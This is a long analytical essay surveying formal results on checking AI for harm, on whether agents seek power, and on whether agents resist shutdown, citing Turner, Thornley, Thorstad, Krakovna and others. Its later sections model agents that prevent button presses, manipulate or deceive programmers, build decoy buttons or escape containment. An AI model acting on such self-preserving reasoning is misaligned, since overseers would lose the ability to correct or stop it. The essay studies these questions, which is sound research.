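Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never clears a harmful program must also block some harmless ones, a drawback called a safety tax. For any such checker, we can write a harmless program, about as long as the checker, that it will never clear. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have cleared a harmful program, which it never does. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

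Few people need that program, so it matters much more whether the checker clears the programs they do need. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can guarantee this without judging every program correctly, but it needs a list it can check programs against, containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Suppose it only has to admit programs whose code never mentions the forbidden operation. A text search is then enough, even though it also rejects some programs that mention the operation but would never execute it.

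A safeguard may not need to predict harm in advance. In HaltHarm, the harm comes from a single labelled operation, HarmHumans(), so a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) can run the program and stop it when it reaches that operation. Pérez-Acle proves that when programs have a time limit, an advance check that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. This is because somebody can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that answers well before the time limit is wrong about that program.

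Outside the proof, harm is rarely clearly marked. A manipulative email may look much like a helpful one, and a program that checks for harm has to tell them apart. This is a serious problem, perhaps the main one, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

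For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program squares its input. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input exactly if T finishes on I, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem would be false without its restriction to input-output behaviour. For example, some Turing machines have exactly twelve internal states and others don't, but an algorithm can decide which do by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues omit the restriction and state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. They infer from it that nobody may be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

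Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to this inference. Fox calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same function always share it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem shows that semantic traits are undecidable, apart from those that every machine has or no machine has. The theorem doesn't settle whether syntactic traits are decidable, and Fox thinks many of the traits people want in an AI are syntactic.

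Fox's definition of a contained machine, for example, requires that the machine leak no dangerous information in its output or while it computes. If a contained machine is given an extra first step that writes a secret in its memory and then erases it, its outputs stay the same, but anyone watching its memory can read the secret. The new machine computes the same function as the original but is not contained, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

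Whether a machine is moral may also depend on how it computes. Fox imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose among three terrible courses. A program that finds the best course after an hour has the same input-output relation as one that finds it in time, but it would be odd to call both moral. Fox similarly argues that a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than the real one.

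This leaves the question open. Fox does not claim that any of these traits is decidable, and proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable, such as having a given number of states and finishing on every input. The objection does not affect the proof that the harming problem is undecidable, because Alfonseca and colleagues derive it directly from the halting problem without using Rice's theorem.

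A similar direct proof probably works for Fox's own definition of containment. If the secret contains the digit 7, we can write a machine that simulates T on I using only 0s and 1s, and prints the secret if T finishes. Unless the 0s and 1s count as a coded leak, this machine is contained exactly when T runs forever, so no algorithm can recognise all contained machines. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, but mainly because people playing an AI have talked human gatekeepers into letting them out. That shows that gatekeepers can fail, but not whether an algorithm can recognise contained machines.

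### Machines that always halt

If no program can check every AI because some might run forever, developers could refuse to build those AIs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AIs from components and operations already proved to have the desired property, and requiring every AI to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

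The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes a way to check an AI that always halts. It assumes we have a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its input is L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and pass each input and output to the judge. This decides whether the network is aligned by the judge's standard, but it is infeasible unless L is small.

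An easier method is to use the judge as a filter while the system runs, replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. For any model that always halts, this guarantees that every output leaving the system is acceptable to the judge. The filter makes the system slower, and less useful whenever the default replaces a good answer. Most of the difficulty is now in building a judge that captures what people want.

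Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing in the model ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore cap the length of the text, but an agent that keeps calling the capped model may still run forever. To prevent this, Melo and colleagues want a counter for the whole system, or an internal parameter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

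The judge also has to examine outputs together, because an agent could send a hundred messages that are each acceptable but harmful in combination. A limit on the number of steps does not prevent this.

Melo and colleagues are clear that halting makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned, and that a decidable question may still take far too long to answer. (Aran Nayebi's work on corrigible agents has a similar pattern, with an undecidable general question and an exception for finite horizons.)

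### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Because real computers have finite memory, a checker can in principle decide whether a fixed machine that receives no new input will ever do harm, despite the halting problem. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it has not stopped after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker can often take shortcuts, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right must take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states.

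An exhaustive search also covers only the machine searched. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a design is harmless at every finite memory size, so that the answer still holds on next year's hardware. Let the design be HaltHarm(T, I), and assume that a machine stops when it runs out of memory. If T finishes, it uses finite memory, so every large enough machine goes on to do harm. If T never finishes, no machine of any size does harm. An algorithm that answered the developer's question for every design would therefore solve the halting problem.

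In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in *all* finite structures. First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". An algorithm can check whether a sentence is true in any one finite structure by going through the cases.

The theorem means that limiting attention to finite systems is not enough to make a universal checker possible. As before, this does not rule out a proof about one particular design, and some designs may well be provably safe at every size. Developers can also check the machine they are about to switch on, and check again when they upgrade it.

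Checking is also harder if a system can rewrite its own program. Suppose an update rule changes the program "run T on I, then stop" to "run T on I, then run HarmHumans()". The original program is harmless whatever T and I are, but the updated one is harmful exactly when T finishes running on I. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it will still be safe after the update, even given the update rule and a proof that the current version is safe.

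This is the harming problem applied to the modified system, and similar remedies are available. Developers could allow only changes they have proved to preserve safety. They could also make the system pause after each change until a checker clears the new version, and keep the old version if the checker can't clear it. Both remedies slow the system's improvement. The pause works only if the system actually waits, because otherwise it acts in the world while running a program that hasn't been cleared.

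### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The trick of building a program around its own checker also leads to a result about AI systems that people rely on for answers. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Everything depends on their definitions, which are very strict:

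- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
- It is trusted by a group of people if all of them assume that it is accurate.
- It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A system would not be human-level in this sense if it could never solve one particular problem whose answer a student can prove, even if it solved a million hard problems.

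Let A be a system that examines a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", where "well-behaved" means that the program finishes on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and uses no randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program that gives its own text to A, which they call the Gödel program. If A outputs "well-behaved", the Gödel program loops forever. Otherwise it returns 0 and stops.

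If A reported "well-behaved", the program would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that report, so the program always stops and is in fact well-behaved. The report "not well-behaved" would also be false, so A must report "don't know". But people who trust A to be accurate can follow the same reasoning, which gives them a short proof that the program is well-behaved, a result A can never report.

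The full proof allows for systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. In this version the Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed complete record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and returns an altered version of P's output. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, P finishes whenever a genuine record ends in "well-behaved", so the Gödel program always finishes too. But if a genuine record of A's run on the Gödel program ended in "well-behaved", the Gödel program, given its own text and that record, would have to return something other than what it returns, which is impossible.

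Allowing some error does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and either give a probability accurate to within 0.25 or abstain. For each such system, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

The human advantage here is limited because the people's proof assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if that assumption is wrong. The problem is also specific to A, because the program contains A's code. A second AI could correctly report that the program is well-behaved, although Panigrahy and Sharan could then write a new Gödel program for that AI.

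Humans can be in the same position. For example, a program might loop forever if Alice declares it well-behaved within an hour, and stop after the hour if she doesn't. If Alice is always accurate, colleagues who trust her can see that the program is well-behaved, but she cannot say so within the hour without making it false. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they grant that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of useful problems.

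A similar theorem applies to systems that check whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided the systems always finish and never enter such a state themselves. If an AI overseer of this kind is never wrong and its users trust it, there is at least one harmless program that the users can recognize as harmless but the overseer cannot. This limitation may not matter much, since the users can clear the program themselves.

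## Whether most goals lead an agent to seek power

The undecidability results hold whatever an AI's goals are. Theorems about power-seeking also assume very little about those goals, but they are meant to predict what the AI will do. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated informally in 2012. Bostrom proposed that achieving intermediate goals such as survival would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics, including some well-known AI researchers, suspected Bostrom and others of projecting human instincts onto machines.

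Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with theorems that don't assume an agent has instincts. They proved that in many Markov decision processes, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Writers on AI risk adopted the result, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites it as a formal statement of Bostrom's thesis. How much the result supports that thesis depends on what "power" and "most" mean in the theorems.

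### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, we draw a reward function at random, work out the best the agent could do from s, and average over many draws:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy, and R(s) is the reward in s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

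Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to Off, an end state it can never leave. The second leads to a junction, where it can choose among three other end states, A, B and C. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The power of Off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

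Now suppose the agent is so patient that only its final state matters. The four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so going to the junction is optimal with probability 3/4. The junction's power is also 3/4 here, but another continuous distribution of rewards would change the power without changing this probability.

The probabilities depend on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about the next step compares Off with the junction itself and is equally likely to prefer either. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post in which Alex Turner explains the theory, applies the same reasoning to noughts and crosses with random rewards for the final positions. At one point, five moves end the game immediately, and a sixth leaves five further outcomes open. For a very patient agent, the sixth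 move is best with probability 1/2, and each of the others with probability 1/10.

### Shuffling the rewards

Real reward functions are not lists of independent random numbers, and the permutation argument does not assume that they are. It starts from any reward function. Suppose the end states at the fork have rewards of 10 for Off, 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. With these rewards, a patient agent switches itself off. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four states. Off gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. A patient agent therefore chooses the junction in 3/4 of the assignments, and the same is true for any four different numbers.

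In Turner and colleagues' definition, most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. The proof relies on swapping the rewards of Off and A. Whenever Off is strictly best, this swap makes the junction strictly best instead. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour Off cannot outnumber those that favour the junction.

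The exchange works only if the environment has a certain symmetry. Once we swap the labels of some pairs of states, every course the agent could follow after the less flexible action must match one it could follow after the more flexible action, including when and how often it visits each state. The agent must also have no other route to the states on either side. Under these conditions, the result holds for every discount factor.

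The fork as described does not qualify, because reaching A takes one step longer than reaching Off. It would qualify if the agent could also stay at the junction forever, which would match staying in Off. The requirement is much weaker for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because the theorem then compares only the states or cycles where an agent can settle. If shutdown is a single end state and the agent could settle in several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions.

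The results cover finite environments that the agent observes completely, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry they rely on. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few very large values can raise it even when another action is optimal for most reward functions.

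### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces the optimal agent with any decision procedure that has adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the reward function a developer uses in training.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" calls a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some shuffle of its settings always turns a choice of the first set into a choice of the second. In a simplified Pac-Man, a utility maximiser's settings are the utilities of three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. It dies if death has the highest utility, but swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes it survive. In general, if n shuffles work and never produce the same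 settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. Even a simple procedure can be retargetable, such as one that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. A procedure that walks into a ghost whatever its settings are is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere could not make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. It can get a key in the first room, but it has to leave to get a sword. If the reward for the key is higher, it may stay. If it does, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. I think this is the most important idea in the paper, because developers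 want training methods they can use for many different tasks.

However, the result depends on what the settings apply to. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder, and four other moves are available. A procedure that assigns rewards to moves will choose one of the four fatal moves under most settings. One that assigns rewards to final outcomes will usually climb down, because the player can reach more outcomes by staying alive. Retargetability leads to power-seeking only when the agent chooses its actions to reach outcomes that require power.

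### Random desires

Philosophers have tested the thesis without using the formal methods of reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

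Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. How much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much it values any other. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them protects its survival. This is consistent with the 3/4 at the fork. A patient agent choosing only between Off and A is also equally likely to prefer either. The agent is more likely to choose the junction because three different plans begin by going there.

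Gallow does find some biases, meaning that Sia chooses certain kinds of act with probability above 1/n when there are n options. One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can guarantee outcome A, guarantee outcome B, or toss a coin between C and D, and each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, instead of a third, because the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single random number. The other biases are towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later.

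These results are much weaker than Bostrom's conclusion. A probability above 1/n may still be far below one half, and Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. However, Gallow's assumption of independence is very strong, since an agent that values a world full of paperclips would presumably value a world with one fewer paperclip about as much.

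In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a formal version of the thesis that does not assume independence. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions, and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

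If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent can usually produce the same results as its death by doing nothing.

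Tarsney grants that real choices rarely meet the conditions of these proofs, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can veto one outcome, and the other three then have probability 1/3 each. In another, the agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three then have probability 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents.

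| Agent | Veto one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents choose differently, and nobody can say which choice is more likely without knowing which kind of agent is more common. That doesn't matter if one of the options is absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get its favourite, so neither agent in the table could do better than to choose absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

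Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behaviour best for AI agents with a good chance of attaining such power. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

### From power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a stronger claim than any of these. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue something, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent can value power without being willing to do anything to get it, just as Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught,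 because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

In the theorems, an agent gains power by getting into a better position to achieve goals, which could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

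Tarsney illustrates power without conflict with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings just by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the choice. People and AI systems that want different things will not defer to each other like this, and an agent that wants to stay on has some reason to act against anyone who can turn it off. I find that plausible, but how far the agent would go depends on what else it values, which the theorems do not specify.

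Thorstad also questions how the theorems count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. At the fork, splitting Off into five end states reduces the share of shuffled rewards that favour the junction from 3/4 to 3/8.

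A defender of the argument could accept this result, but then developers could deal with the threat by offering their agents a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. That seems right to me, but it also undermines the original argument. If we can infer little about whether an agent would go to Dreamland from the number of states there, we can also infer little about whether it would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

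### From "most reward functions" to the goals training produces

An agent acts on its own goals, even if most shuffled versions of them would lead it to act differently. If the patient agent at the fork gets a reward of 10 for Off and 5, 2 and 0 for the other three outcomes, it switches itself off. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those rewards, 18 would make it stay on, but that matters only if training could easily have produced one of those 18 instead.

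Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a villain. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the values among them favour a crime. But people do not get their values by shuffling, so this does not show that Thorstad came close to becoming a criminal.

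Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent agent could learn enough morality from imperfect training to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. This may be true, but it is an empirical prediction, and Thorstad's evidence includes a chatbot saying, when asked, that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act. Thorstad's objection removes a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown, but it does not show that they will accept it.

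Turner and colleagues noted that their definition of "most" gives every shuffle equal weight, although designers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others and usually try to choose a good one. They added that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count could overstate or understate how often the rewards designers actually write favour staying on. Designers usually reward a task, which can give an agent a reason to stay on regardless of how many other reward functions would do the same, as in the off-switch example. Ordinary task rewards might favour staying on more often than the shuffles suggest, and rewards written with shutdown in mind might do so much less often.

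We could know an agent's reward function without knowing its goal. In reinforcement learning, rewards determine how training adjusts a network's weights. The network may come to pursue the reward, or something else that correlated with it during training. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote. Their prediction about advanced trained agents depends on the claim that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, which they think is true but label as speculation.

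One could instead try to count the possible results of training. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) explains why counting functions does not work. It criticizes a related argument that trained AIs will probably scheme against their developers because many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than not.

A network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers might see 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost all functions that fit those examples are useless at addition, because they can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as the answer to each of the other pairs. One chosen at random would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. Trained networks do learn to add, because training makes some functions much more likely than others, and counting the functions doesn't take this into account.

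A better calculation would weight each function by how likely training is to produce it. The share of possible parameter settings that implement a function may be a reasonable guide to that likelihood, but nobody knows how to calculate the share that would make a large model seek power. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents relies on an assumption about which goals training is likely to produce, so the same question applies to that assumption.

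Turner's view of the theorems has changed a great deal. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the forum post explaining them, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner attributed this irrelevance to the post's unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In the 2024 memo, Turner regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems and lists both papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

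In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, some readers objected that the people Turner criticised had never meant to count functions. Another argued that developers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if deep learning does not guarantee that they will succeed. If an AI would be misaligned even when learning worked perfectly, this reader argued, expecting imperfect learning to make it safe is like hoping a rocket will reach the moon because of errors in the equations. That is a good reason to worry about a bad reward function, but the argument applies to the particular function a developer uses and does not depend on how many of its shuffled versions favour power.

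## Whether agents will resist being switched off

In the power-seeking theorems, shutdown is one of many ways for an agent to lose options. Other theorems are about shutdown specifically, and they rely on assumptions about what an agent prefers, or about which goals its training could have taught it, rather than on a count of all possible reward functions.

### Corrigibility and the price of shutdown

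Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

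Soares and colleagues object to penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button as a way to stop it resisting shutdown. They argue that the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

One model treats the shutdown button as a small version of the wider problem. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent is scored on its ordinary objective. If they do, it gets a fixed reward c for shutting down. It has been proved that in this model the agent will give up some reward to make a press less likely if c is too low, and to make one more likely if c is too high.

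| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the button | 10 | 1/2 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 1/10 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 9/10 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent does better to discourage a press than to ignore the button when c is below 7.75, and does better to provoke a press when c is above 10.25. An agent that would gain from a press but can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. Between the two thresholds the agent ignores the button, and several proposed designs try to keep it in that range.

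### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires less of an agent than corrigibility does. The agent must shut down when the button is pressed, not interfere with the button, and otherwise act competently, but it need not repair a broken button or let anyone rewrite its code. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why even this is difficult. The theorems apply only to agents that could interfere with the button. They don't cover DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which presumably doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them if it did.

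In the first theorem, the agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, people keep control of the button, and the agent expects a press with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause (which Thorstad calls Press) raises it to h. The choice changes only this probability, not the agent's prospects after a press or its prospects without one.

Thornley assumes that the agent never takes an option when it prefers another, and adds six conditions.

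| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Whether the agent prefers X to Y does not depend on what else is on offer |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present options by those predictions |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button |
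| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a lower one |

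The theorem is that an agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, and will reliably choose Cause if it has the opposite preference.

Suppose a research agent wants to discover facts. It expects to find 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 1/10 under Prevent, 1/2 under Leave and 9/10 under Cause. The agent then expects 9.4 facts from Prevent, 7 from Leave and 4.6 from Cause, so it chooses Prevent. It would make the same choice however small the gap, even if it expected 4.01 facts without a press and 4 with one, because preventing a press has no downside in this setting.

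The proof does not need numbers of this kind. Since the agent doesn't care about the manipulation itself, it finds the three outcomes where the button is pressed equally good, and it is also indifferent among the three where the button is not pressed. Backward Induction then reduces its options to three gambles between the same two prizes. Better Chances implies that it prefers the gamble most likely to yield the prize it prefers.

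The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack a preference. Suppose the research agent may run for a short or a long time, finding between 0 and 5 facts either way, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. If it were indifferent between one short run and two different long runs, it would have to be indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers the one that finds more facts. In at least 30 pairs, then, the agent either prefers to stop early or prefers to carry on. Completeness is the weakest assumption, because an agent can have preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé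 egg and the wedding album, and Thornley's own proposed solution relies on them.

Preventing a press of the shutdown button would normally take time or other resources. The third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes give these up to stay on. Suppose the research agent would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 now and nothing at the next step. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down at the next step and finding nothing during that step before shutting down. Then it would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than find 50 now and shut down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on for one more step. A more patient agent would give up more, and people generally want patient agents because most worthwhile tasks take many steps.

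### What a request tells the agent

Thorstad argues that the model leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked, and a request can change them. When Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it would rather do that, and does.

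In Thorstad's enriched model, a person can first send a request, which the agent takes into account before it chooses among the three options. One effect is on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the research agent cares about catastrophes as well as facts, and counts a catastrophe as −1,000. The request persuades it that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing one. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, which is less than the 4 it gets from a press. By Thornley's own theorem, the agent now chooses Cause. That breaks Thornley's rule against causing a press, but Thorstad's version of the problem allows it. (The off-switch game, in which an agent learns about its objective from what people do, works on a similar principle.)

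The request also makes blocking the button an act of disobedience, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. It therefore fails the third condition in the table, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

A defender of Thornley can answer that both effects depend on what the agent cares about. If it cares only about facts, it mainly learns from the request that a button press is coming, which gives it more reason to act. The defender can also argue that a request changes an agent's beliefs only once the agent receives it, so an agent that expects a request might act beforehand, for instance by persuading its operator that everything is fine.

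Thorstad anticipates the first answer and says defenders would have to argue for it. Thornley gives reasons to think developers will struggle to build agents that *always* do what people want, but it is a big step from there to agents so unconcerned with human wishes that they cause an existential catastrophe after emphatic warnings.

Thornley thinks that training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button could be at most part of the solution. A developer could reward an agent for letting a person reach the button, and still not know whether it had learned to leave the button alone or only to avoid the kinds of blocking that came up in training. It might still build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually attractive opportunity to manipulate the button. Thorstad replies that developers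 need this special training only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

Thorstad and Thornley are partly asking different questions. Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that dangerous resistance is likely. The theorem does not show this, because it doesn't address how much trained agents care what people ask of them. Thornley asks whether developers can be sure, rather than plausibly guess, that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone. The theorem is a useful checklist for this, because a developer who is sure of it must also be sure that the agent violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

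### Goals that fit the training

Thornley's theorem takes the agent's preferences as given. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which preferences training is likely to produce. They start from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its behavior in training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

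Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to learn any of these. Then they place it in a state it never visited in training, where it can shut down or do something else.

Suppose an agent can shut down for a single reward of 6 or stay on and collect 2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying on is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 2 and staying on is worth 12, so the agent stays on.

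The alternative to shutdown here is a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can be certain of returning to. If shutdown was the best choice, swapping the rewards of the two states makes the recurrent state better, provided the agent is patient enough that its discounted visits there add up to more than one. Shutdown could have been the best choice only if it had the larger reward, and after the swap the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. Both states lie outside the training, so the swapped reward function should fit the training just as well as the original.

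The same permutation argument applies here, restricted to rewards that training leaves open. If there are n suitable recurrent states, there are n different swaps, so at least n training-compatible goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it. An agent with a goal chosen at random from this set therefore avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), or at least 90% with nine such states.

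The proof assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. It also seems to require that the agent can't get from those states to the new situation. If an action the agent never took in training led there, a swap could make the new situation valuable enough for that action to become the best one, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the training.

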